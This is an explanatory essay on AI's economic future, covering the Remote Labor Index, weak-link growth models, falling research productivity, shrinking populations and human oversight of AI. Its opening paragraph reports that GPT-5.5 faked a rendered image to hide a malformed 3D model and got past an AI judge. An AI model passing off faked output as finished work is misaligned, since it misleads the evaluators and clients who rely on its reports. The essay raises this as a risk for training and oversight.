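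The gap is most likely to last in work without checkable answers. Recordings show what an expert did but not whether it was a good idea, and the obvious substitute for an expert's verdict is another AI. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it until its verdicts on older models' work matched those of human evaluators. But it accepted 17.9% of projects by the newer GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom while its 3D model was malformed. Catching that required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI systems are still bad at. A developer who trained models to satisfy this judge would risk teaching them to produce convincing fakes.

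However, the same judge ranked the models in nearly the right order. Training can use a judge that can tell which of two pieces of work is better, even if it rates both too highly, as long as the models don't learn to exploit its blind spots. AI also only has to match people, who themselves learn to make strategy or judge research from slow, ambiguous feedback. The failures of taste that Mollick and Epoch AI describe, like those of the research agents in the CRUX evaluation, show that the best models had not caught up with people by late 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2036, let alone 2076.

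Legal liability, by contrast, can keep people in place after the technical gap has closed. A hospital that could be sued over a mistake wants a qualified person to take responsibility, and an AI cannot lose its licence or pay damages. Some jurisdictions go further, and Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI. Such rules could preserve a great many jobs for a long time, but they wouldn't make AI less capable, and legislators could repeal them once people had good evidence that the machines did better. A country that kept its rules would also see what happened in countries that didn't.

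The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of the timescale. AI's success rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in eight months, which multiplied the odds of success by about seven. If the odds kept growing at that rate, AI would pass on 58% of the projects after another eight months, 91% after sixteen and 99% after a little over two years. Two data points cannot establish a trend, and part of the improvement came from the better set-up, so the true pace may be much slower. But even at a fifth of that pace, the gap in this kind of work would close in little more than a decade. For AI to stay this uneven for generations, it would have to remain unreliable at work the index hardly covers, where mistakes are rare and disastrous or where people cannot agree on what a good answer is.

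## Why might growth stay modest even if most work is automated?

Output might still grow at roughly its old pace even if AI becomes reliable at most jobs and firms have had time to adopt it. This is because when an economy can do most things very cheaply, its money and workers shift to the things that are still expensive to do.

### The Baumol effect

Suppose a haircut and a shirt each take an hour of work, so they cost the same. Then new machines let a factory worker make ten shirts an hour, while a haircut still takes an hour. Factory wages rise, and barbershops must raise theirs too or lose their staff. A haircut now costs as much as ten shirts, so a customer who buys one of each spends 91% of the money on the haircut, up from half.

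The customer is better off, because the two purchases together used to take 2 hours' pay and now take 1.1. But another tenfold improvement in the factory would reduce the total only to 1.01 hours, because past improvements have already made shirts a small part of it.

The economists William Baumol and William Bowen described this pattern in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet, which needs four players however productive the rest of the economy becomes. In American farming, by contrast, productivity rose quickly and the sector's share of the economy shrank. Farms employed 21.5% of US workers in 1930 and 1.9% in 2000, while their share of national output fell from 7.7% to 0.7%. William Nordhaus found in 2008 that, across US industries from 1948 to 2001, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with a fall in relative prices of almost one point.

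### Weak links

Growth economists express the same idea with a formula that combines many tasks into total output:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task *i* done, and αᵢ is that task's weight, where the weights sum to one. Σ is the sum over all tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is close to zero, tasks work in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. If σ is one or more, an unlimited amount of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited. If σ is below one, every task is essential, and the scarce ones limit total output.

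At an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes a simple average of a particular kind. Let half the tasks be ones that machines take over and half be ones that only people can do, with equal weights:

Y = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ M + ½ ÷ H)

M is the output of each task in the machines' half and H the output of each task in the people's half. Both start at 1, so Y also starts at 1. If the output of the machines' tasks becomes free and unlimited, the first term disappears and Y rises to 2. If the displaced workers then move to the people's half, H doubles and Y reaches 4, and better machines can't raise it any further.

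| Output of each automated task | Total output if displaced workers stay idle | Total output if they move | Share of spending on human tasks if they move | Workers' total pay if they move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.3 | 83% | 2.8 |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 3.9 | 98% | 3.8 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 4 | 100% | 4 |

Almost all spending eventually goes to work that people still do, as it did with haircuts. Total pay eventually quadruples, but workers are no better off if a machine only doubles the output of its tasks, and they become poorer if it raises output by less. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, likewise argues that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. He wrote a week after the company Block announced that it would cut its staff from 10,000 to fewer than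 6,000 because of AI.

A fourfold gain spread over 70 years amounts to growth of 2% a year. The ceiling depends heavily on how many tasks are left. In the same example, automating half of tasks raises output fourfold, but automating 90% would raise it a hundredfold, and automating 99% would raise it ten thousandfold. Weak links therefore keep growth modest only while people still have a good deal of work to do, or while the last tasks are automated slowly.

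### What free software would add

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a formula for estimating the gain in output from making a set of tasks free and unlimited. If those tasks now take a share *s* of spending, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1−*s*))^(σ/(1−σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Software accounts for about 2% of US output, so if σ is one half, unlimited free software would raise that output by about 2%.

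They also consider a much larger change, in which all cognitive work becomes free. Labour receives about two thirds of output, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output would rise by about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the same 19% from Charles Jones's latest article, but there the automated work makes up half of all inputs. The figures agree only if the later calculation uses an elasticity of 0.2, which would make the remaining tasks even harder to replace.

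The gain is small partly because the calculation assumes that nothing else changes. If the displaced office workers all moved into the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Firms would also build more machines. Growth models have to account for these changes.

### Models in which automation continues

In a 2019 model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, machines take over more tasks each year at a pace set by assumption. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI in this model could in principle replace people in generating ideas and so produce a singularity, meaning growth without limit in a finite time, but the sectors that are difficult to improve keep growth bounded. Growth is no longer bounded if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

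In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus tested US data for signs of a coming growth explosion, such as accelerating productivity growth and a rising capital share of income. If information can easily replace other inputs, its share of spending should also grow as it gets cheaper. Most of the tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

A similar series in Jones and Tonetti's paper supports the same conclusion. Computers' share of business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, although a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Prices fell faster than use grew, as the weak-link formula predicts. However, the series largely predates the recent boom in data centres, and a sustained rise in the share would be a reason to doubt that the elasticity is low.

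Automation has continued for 150 years without raising the growth rate. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu offered an explanation in 2024. Capital's share of income rises when machines take over new tasks, but it falls when machines improve at tasks they already do, because those tasks get cheaper. If the two effects cancel out, the economy can grow steadily while automation continues indefinitely.

The spread of automation and the Baumol effect need not cancel out. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Bryant Xia, machines get better at a task by accumulating data about it. When tasks are complements, capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with little data, so those tasks catch up. The spread of automation then outweighs the Baumol effect, and capital's share rises as the economy moves towards full automation. Which model applies depends heavily on whether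 the last tasks lack data simply because nobody has collected it, or because the tasks resist machines for some other reason.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate covers only ten years and needs much less theory. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over by the average saving on each. For example, if AI took over 5% of work and cut its cost by 15%, the gain would be 0.75% over the decade. Acemoglu's figures imply that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, the two estimates add up to about 1% and 7%. That difference matters a lot for government budgets, but neither gain would be a break with the past. Both estimates also reflect what researchers knew about AI in 2024, when it could do far less.

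### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti took a longer view, using official figures for the US private business sector (1950–2023), farming (1950–2021), and computers, motor vehicles, retail and software (1987–2017). In their model, firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches, the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than a person would.

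To separate these effects, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to search the literature. For each sector, it listed at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far each had been automated in different years. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

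They also had to assume something about which tasks were automated first, and they assumed that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as solving complex equations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. If firms had instead automated tasks that used little labour, the method would overstate how much automation contributed.

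Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them. At an elasticity of 0.3, this accounts for about 2.4 points a year (1.7 ÷ 0.7), enough to explain all of that growth. On these figures, people have hardly improved at the individual tasks they still do, apart from the effect of more schooling, which the official data already remove. Machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

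Jones and Tonetti ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use kept improving at their actual rate. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If firms had stopped in 1987, software would have lost half of its later productivity growth and the computer industry a fifth. For AI, this implies that growth depends on automating more tasks, because improvement at tasks machines already handle adds little.

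The 87% estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 it falls to 57%, still most of the growth. But if ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, improvements in people and other causes could explain as much as 1.1 of the 1.2 points of annual productivity growth, and the method could no longer show that automation had mattered much. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency, but agreement between runs would not prove that ChatGPT's estimates for factories in 1957 were right.

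### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Research produces ideas, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger output funds more research. In their slow scenario, machines keep improving at the pace they have across the whole business sector since 1950. In the fast one, every industry behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved at least 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

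The results have changed from draft to draft, and the newest are in slides that Charles Jones presented in May 2026. In the slow simulation, income per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060, and growth doesn't reach 3% a year until about 2080. The gain for 2060 was 19% in January and 13% in March. In the fast simulation, growth passes 7% in 2030 and reaches 13% in 2040, up from 9.6% in the March draft. According to the March draft, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Physical limits would intervene first.

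The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7%. US output per hour was growing at less than half that rate in late 2026, so the economy has not followed this path so far, though it could later.

Neither simulation settles into modest growth. The slow one is often quoted as evidence that AI will change little, but its growth rate keeps rising for as long as machines keep taking over tasks. In the March draft, if the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth heads for

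*g* = Φ*n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

where *g* is the long-run growth of income per person, *n* is population growth, and Φ measures how strongly the feedback loop amplifies itself. The slow simulation has a Φ of 0.95. With population growing at 1% a year, which is itself doubtful, long-run growth comes to 19%. The economy merely takes a very long time to get there.

That number is extremely sensitive to the automation rate. If everything else stays the same, a rate of 1.75% a year instead of 1.7% would bring Φ to one, where growth explodes. At half the measured rate, long-run growth would be only about 1.3%. In January the slow case was beyond the threshold. The March revision changed the distant future from an explosion to steady growth but hardly altered the forecast for the next forty years. The model is informative about the coming decades but provides very little information about the next century.

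AI could be dangerous even while growth stays slow. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because damaging a single link can do great harm. A criminal with an AI that excels at software could attack the financial system long before AI had automated enough tasks to raise growth.

### Objections to the slow forecast

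Many critics accept the weak-link formula but reject the assumptions economists use in it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that in Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task through a single stock of knowledge. In reality, inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where they could earn the most. The Baumol effect strengthens this argument because tasks that resist automation take a growing share of spending, which increases the reward for automating them.

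However, the reward for automating bottlenecks is not new. Health care and education have become steadily more expensive for decades, and anyone who could have automated a large part of either would have made a fortune. Yet American universities had 16 students per teacher in both 1981 and 2011. The measured automation rate already includes whatever inventors achieved under these incentives. The objection therefore holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to automate than earlier tools did, which is plausible for paperwork and diagnosis but less obviously so for nursing.

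Coey also suggests treating AI as digital labour, a third kind of input beside machines and people. Companies could multiply it by investing in it, so it would not be scarce like human labour, which grows slowly. But Jones and Tonetti already allow capital to replace people completely at a task, so calling AI labour changes little by itself. The effect on growth depends on whether digital workers can do the last tasks, including the physical ones, and how fast companies can add them.

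*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth. An economy that doubles its workers and machines should roughly double its output, and more than double it if its ideas also improve. An economy can't turn extra output directly into more people, but it can spend that output on more AI workers, which then produce still more. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine counterarguments, including bottlenecks, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They think explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted because regulation, physical bottlenecks and the pace of automation remain uncertain.

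Jones and Tonetti's model also cannot represent recursive self-improvement, because it does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. Adding that distinction doesn't necessarily remove the weak links, since AI research has its own bottlenecks, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its model. However, in a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

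The most important objection is that the slow simulation is calibrated to data that end in 2023, before AI had much effect on them. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another, and that a century of earlier automation is therefore a poor guide. It predicts robots with general human-level abilities around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30% by 2040. Its author thinks Jones's model would produce much the same forecast with these assumptions.

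Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation only partly answers this, because it also relies on past data, from the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Robots also remain unreliable, even in simulation, and Jones cites the slow arrival of self-driving cars in his slides as a warning. Still, a forecast that assumes 2% of human tasks will be automated each year needs a reason to expect that AI won't raise that rate, and the historical average alone doesn't provide one.

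### What would make modest growth permanent

Growth can stay low permanently only if some essential tasks are never automated. Jones and Tonetti simulate this by reserving 3% of tasks for people. In their simulation, capital's share of income eventually falls to zero as the automated tasks become almost free, and growth falls to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks. They set that rate at 0.5% a year by judgement.

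Even this world has a lot of growth left before it reaches that point. In their data, people now do 19% of tasks. If that share fell to 3% and all other tasks became free, their formulas imply that income per person would rise about eighteenfold, even with no improvement in human skills. That would take about 145 years at 2% a year. In the slow simulation, nobody could tell from growth statistics for about 75 years whether the economy was on the path with permanent weak links or the explosive one.

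Jones and Tonetti mention several tasks that may need people for decades, including comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. But these tasks may not need people permanently. Rewiring a building, for example, is hard for reasons that engineers can work on. A technical barrier would be permanent only if no later generation of machines could overcome it.

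Bottlenecks other than human labor could also limit growth. Bayesian Investor expects the main ones after 2030 to be things like energy. Land and minerals could also hold output back. Scarce energy might keep growth modest without creating jobs for people, and machines could still do nearly all the work. Growth could therefore stay modest permanently even after a decisive transition.

Human preference is more likely to be a lasting barrier, because better machines would not remove it. Few people would watch robots play football for long, and people may want a human judge, priest or teacher even when a machine would do as well, which makes the human essential to the task by definition.

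But the Baumol effect makes a preference for human providers increasingly expensive. As machines make everything else cheaper, the relative price of an hour of a person's time rises, even compared with a machine's version of the same service. Human providers keep most of the spending only if customers respond weakly to that price gap, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between, for example, a human teacher and an artificial one is below one. Music is a discouraging precedent, because although people still pay to hear a quartet play in a hall, most of the music they listen to now is recorded.

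## What if AI stalls while research gets harder and populations shrink?

Most forecasts of modest growth assume that technology keeps improving at roughly its past pace. If AI stalls, people will still have to do most of the research behind those improvements. Each researcher already adds less to growth than earlier researchers did, and the number of researchers may start to fall within a few decades.

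### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares how fast technologies improve with the research effort behind them. It divides research spending by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers, then divides the growth rate by that number to get research productivity.

Computer chips are their best-known example. The density of chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline* (2017), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes other case studies in agriculture and medicine. Bloom and colleagues compared crop yields with research on seeds, and years of life saved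 with the number of clinical trials and publications. Research productivity fell in both fields.

A fall in research productivity in one field proves little, because every technology runs out of easy improvements and inventors move on to newer ones. The estimate for the whole US economy is stronger evidence because it includes those newer technologies. Research productivity there halves every 13 years, or falls about 5% a year, according to a passage from the study quoted in Warsh's *The great productivity stagnation*. Growth held up fairly well only because the effective number of researchers rose more than twentyfold from the 1930s. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up study by Böing and Hünermund, which applied the same method to China and Germany and also found a decline.

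Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions whether "harder" is the right word. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as percentage improvements. An extra tonne of wheat per hectare is a 50% improvement on a yield of two tonnes but only 10% on a yield of ten. If researchers added one tonne every decade, their measured productivity would fall even though each tonne was no harder to add than the last. The objection is fair but matters little for forecasting, because growth is also a percentage and slows in either case unless research effort rises.

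### How much research does growth need?

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, uses a standard equation for growth that comes from new ideas. In its simplest form it is:

*g* = α × N ÷ A^β

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, N is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The difficulty parameter, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When technology improves by 1%, each researcher's contribution to growth falls by about β%. Jones takes a value of about 3 from Bloom and colleagues, so research productivity falls by 5% a year when technology grows by about 1.7% a year.

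Chips are the most famous example of falling research productivity, but they are a mild case by this measure. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year while chip density rose by about 40% a year, so β was only around 0.2. This parameter is the inverse of *r*, which measures the returns to AI software research. A β of 3 therefore means an *r* of one third, far below the value of one required for a self-sustaining feedback loop.

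For growth to stay constant, N ÷ A^β must stay constant, so the number of researchers must grow β times as fast as technology. If β is 3, technology growth of 1% a year requires the number of researchers to grow by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

Population growth has never been enough to supply this. If the share of people doing research stayed fixed, 1% annual population growth would support only a third of a percent of annual technology growth. The rest of the growth came from sources that must eventually run out, such as longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights an estimate that such temporary factors account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in the United States since the 1950s.

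If research effort stopped growing but did not shrink, progress would slow but never end. If technology were initially improving by 1% a year, it would reach 1.6 times its starting level after a century and 3.1 times after a thousand years.

### The ceiling

A shrinking population changes this result, because people will then do only a finite amount of research in total. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year forever, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at the initial level. If it falls by 0.5% a year, the total is 200 years.

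The equation turns this total into a limit on technology. Set A to 1 at the start, with growth of 1% a year and β equal to 3. Each year of research at the initial level then adds 0.03 to A³. A hundred years' worth adds 3, so A³ can rise from 1 to 4 and no further. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling of 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times its initial level. With a decline of 0.5% a year, the ceiling is 7^(1/3), or about 1.9. The general formula is:

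ceiling = (1 + β*g* ÷ η)^(1/β)

where *g* is the initial growth rate and η is the rate at which the number of researchers falls.

Technology never quite reaches the ceiling, but most of the slowdown comes early. In the 1% case, growth falls to 0.28% a year after 50 years and 0.13% after a century. Technology gets halfway to its ceiling in about 49 years. Jones gives 85 to 133 years, which matches a decline of 0.5% a year.

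Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result and finds it in several kinds of growth model. Under a different assumption about how much researchers duplicate each other's work, people end up about 90% richer instead of 60%. Because the population is shrinking, income would level off even if ideas never got harder to find, though at a higher point, about 2.7 times its initial level.

Machines and buildings wear out at 3–5% a year or more, faster than the population is likely to shrink, so the people who remain would not get richer by having more of them each. Land does not wear out, but a person with unlimited land and nobody to trade with would still be poor. The model is too optimistic in assuming that knowledge is never lost. Jones mentions that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, though the economist Michael Kremer, who studied the case, thought such losses mattered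 little for the world as a whole.

A better objection is that researchers are a small minority, so their number can rise while the population falls. Jones's simplified model leaves this out because it treats everyone as a potential source of ideas. If countries gradually raised the share of people in research tenfold, that would offset about 230 years of population decline at 1% a year. Many able people could fill those jobs, since poverty in China and India and barriers to women inventors have kept them out of research. But the share can't exceed 100%, and ideas would keep getting harder to find. After those 230 years, technology would be at about twice its initial level, and it would eventually level off at 2.2 times the initial level.

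### How fast might populations shrink?

The ceiling applies only once the number of researchers starts to fall, and the world's population is still growing. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that it will peak in the 2080s and decline slightly to 10.2 billion in 2100. It puts world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, one fewer than in about 1990. The population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, home to 28% of the world's people. The UN Population Division still listed this edition as current in October 2026.

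Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, expect the decline to begin much sooner. They think world fertility has probably already fallen below the replacement rate, the number of children per woman that keeps a population constant, which is about 2.1 in rich countries and 2.2 worldwide because more children die young in poor countries. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier and 1.3 billion lower than the UN projects. Recent data support them to some extent, since the 37 countries with new figures had 9.3% fewer births than the UN had projected.

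They also estimated a separate fertility trend since 1950 for each of 236 countries. Of these, 219 were falling and none had levelled off. The fall has been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women, the groups that forecasters had expected to keep the average up.

The next table shows the long-run effects of different fertility rates. It assumes 30 years between generations, a replacement rate of 2.1, a fixed share of people in research, initial technology growth of 1% a year and a β of 3. The last column lists the places where Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick guess fertility might settle near each rate.

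| Children per woman | Population change per year | Population left after a century | Ceiling on technology | Possible examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | −0.5% | 60% | 1.9 times | Very religious societies |
| 1.5 | −1.1% | 33% | 1.5 times | Northern Europe |
| 1.2 | −1.9% | 15% | 1.4 times | Latin America |
| 1.0 | −2.5% | 8% | 1.3 times | East Asia |

Nobody knows whether fertility will stay so low for a century. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) examines the best evidence so far, the number of children that women born in the same years have over their lifetimes. Annual birth rates can dip when women postpone having children and recover later, but postponement alone doesn't change lifetime numbers. Where lifetime numbers have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Policies to encourage births can change annual rates a lot without changing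 lifetime numbers much. Aris reports that in Singapore, which has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year, annual fertility fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

Geruso and Spears wrote their 2025 book *After the Spike* for a wider audience. The title refers to a chart on which population shoots up over a few centuries and may fall just as steeply. They argue that a smaller population would come too late to help with climate change, and that fewer people would make fewer discoveries. They want the population to stabilise. A stable population would remove Jones's ceiling, but it wouldn't be enough to keep growth constant.

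### Would high-fertility groups reverse the decline?

Some groups have many more children than their neighbours. Jones mentions ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, whose fertility has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If children raised in such groups also have large families, the groups will make up a growing share of the population and overall fertility will rise again. Jason Collins and Lionel Page made this case in 2019 in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future*. UN forecasters had assumed that fertility in countries with small families would settle near a fixed long-run level. Collins and Page instead assumed that children partly inherit their parents' tendency to have more or fewer children, and projected a larger future population.

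Samuel Arenberg and colleagues, including Geruso and Spears, replied in 2022 in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. They accept that family size runs in families. But a high-fertility group grows only if its members have enough children and enough of those children stay. In a simple version, with nobody joining from outside, the group's size multiplies in each generation by

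(children per woman ÷ 2.1) × share of children who stay

To avoid shrinking, a group with three children per woman has to keep 70% of its children as members, while a group with seven has to keep only 30%. A group of one million people that keeps 80% would grow to 8 billion in about 275 years with seven children per woman, and in about 2,000 years with three.

The dispute is largely about whether some groups can keep very high fertility for centuries, and the record so far supports Arenberg and colleagues. In recent decades, fertility has fallen almost everywhere, even though people from large families tend to have larger families themselves. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect fertility in very religious societies to hold at only about 1.8 children per woman. But under the formula, one group that resists the trend is enough, and there are many candidates. A recovery over several centuries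 is quite plausible, but a long decline would come first.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, writes on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, that he expects innovation to almost stop as the population and the economy shrink, because a smaller economy tries fewer new things and offers inventors smaller markets. This slowdown would last for centuries, until insular, fertile groups such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox had grown large enough to replace the present culture. He thinks human-level AI could prevent this if it arrived before the decline went too far.

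Hanson's halt is more abrupt than Jones's slowdown. A century of decline at 1% a year from a peak of 9 billion would leave about 3.3 billion people, roughly as many as in the mid-1960s. Innovation thrived then with far fewer researchers than today, so a small market alone wouldn't stop it, although inventors in the 1960s had easier ideas left to find. It is also uncertain whether research would later resume, since the Amish restrict technology and might not take it up even if there were billions of them.

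### How much would AI have to contribute?

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say that AI could change their outlook. Smith (2026) makes a similar connection in the blog post *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came*, starting from the ageing crowds in a Tokyo neighbourhood once known for its youth culture. The growth equation shows how much AI would have to contribute.

Suppose AI multiplies what each researcher gets done, and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year. If the multiplier grows by 1% a year, it cancels the decline and removes the ceiling on technology, although growth still slows as ideas get harder to find. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, AI must also supply the 3% annual increase in research effort that people used to supply, so the multiplier has to grow by about 4% a year. Each researcher would then need to get seven times as much done after 50 years as at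 the start, and 50 times as much after a century.

A one-off gain has a much weaker effect. If AI doubles research effort and then stops improving, the total amount of future research doubles but is still finite. In the formula, doubling effort doubles the initial *g*, which raises the ceiling exactly as much as halving the rate of decline. The table also includes larger one-off gains.

| One-off gain in research effort | Ceiling, researchers falling 1% a year | Ceiling, researchers falling 0.5% a year | Years until growth is back to 1%, researchers falling 1% a year |
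|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times | 1.9 times | 0 |
| 2 times | 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 13 |
| 3.3 times | 2.2 times | 2.8 times | 19 |
| 10 times | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 25 |
| 100 times | 6.7 times | 8.4 times | 28 |

A tenfold gain makes technology grow by 10% a year at first, but the last column shows that growth is back to 1% after only 25 years. Even an enormous gain can't keep growth above 1% for more than 29 years, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. People would end up much richer than without AI but would reach the slow period at about the same time.

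The row for 3.3 times shows the most that AI can speed up a research project if it cannot speed up 30% of the work. An AI stuck at that point would raise the ceiling from 1.6 to 2.2.

### What AI had done for research by late 2026

AI has had a large effect in mathematics and at companies like Anthropic, but its effect on research as a whole is much harder to measure. Mathematicians need no laboratories, and AI developers can test many of their ideas on a computer, while most research on materials, crops or medicines has to wait for physical experiments.

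The survey by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology covers more ordinary work. Researchers reported saving about seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do about 21% more, enough to offset 19 years of a 1% annual decline in their numbers. Spread over the four years since chatbots reached the mass market, the gain is about 5% a year, slightly more than the 4% needed to keep technology growing at its old pace. But these estimates are probably too high, because the researchers estimated the savings themselves and many had a growing backlog of untested ideas.

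The timing also makes AI more likely to outpace population decline. Populations shrink over generations, and the world's may not peak for 30 to 60 years, while AI has been changing from month to month. The ceiling would matter only if AI's contribution grew by less than 1% a year from some point on, which means an almost complete stall lasting well into the second half of the century. A shrinking economy would make such a stall somewhat more likely. A new chip factory costs about the same however many customers it has, so a smaller market would pay for fewer new generations of chips.

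Much would then depend on what AI could do when it stalled. In the table, AI is a tool whose benefits shrink with the number of people using it. If AI could do research without people, research effort would depend instead on the number of computers, which an economy could maintain even as its population fell. Technology would then keep improving slowly, with no ceiling, even if AI itself never got better. If AI stalled at the level of the agents in the CRUX evaluation, which lacked research judgement, it would still be the kind of tool the table assumes.

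## What would a settled world of this kind be like to live in?

Growth equations can project incomes in 2100, but they don't describe how people would earn them or what they would argue about. The closest thing to such a description is the second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today's, people and organisations keep most of the control, and controlling AI takes up a growing share of people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to sketch 2035 or 2045 because they think political choices could still lead to radically different futures. A fuller picture that includes pensions, elections and an AI industry has to be inferred from economics.

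### Directing and checking machines

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their time telling AI systems exactly what to do and overseeing the results. *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts analysis they reviewed in draft, quotes their reasons. One is that specifying a task takes a lot of effort, as anyone who has paid an outside firm to write software knows. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to keep people in charge mostly out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and they want regulation to reinforce this.

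In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan applies the idea to software. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, test the product, maintain it and take responsibility for it. Writing and debugging was perhaps a third of the work. If AI reduced the time for that third to zero and changed nothing else, an engineer would get 1.5 times as much done, which is a large gain but not a reason to eliminate engineers' jobs. Narayanan compares future workers to crane operators, and to sailors who moved from rowing to navigating once ships had engines.

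Pay would depend on how much of a job people still did. Charles Jones argues that automating 75% of a job's tasks can raise wages, because the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Where AI takes over every task, as it may for Uber drivers, Jones expects wages to fall.

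Checking an AI's work could be dreary, and people may do it badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) warns that people who make final decisions with an AI's help may rely on it too much, lose track of the situation and lose their own skills. Suppose an AI makes one serious mistake in 1,000 cases and its supervisor checks 50 cases a day. The supervisor will encounter about one mistake a month. If the AI becomes ten times as reliable, that falls to about one a year, and hardly anyone could stay alert for it. Today's supervisors learned to spot mistakes by doing the work themselves, but firms would have little reason to pay beginners to do that work once AI does it. Narayanan tries to master a task before using AI for it, but a firm would find that hard to do if its rivals skipped that step.

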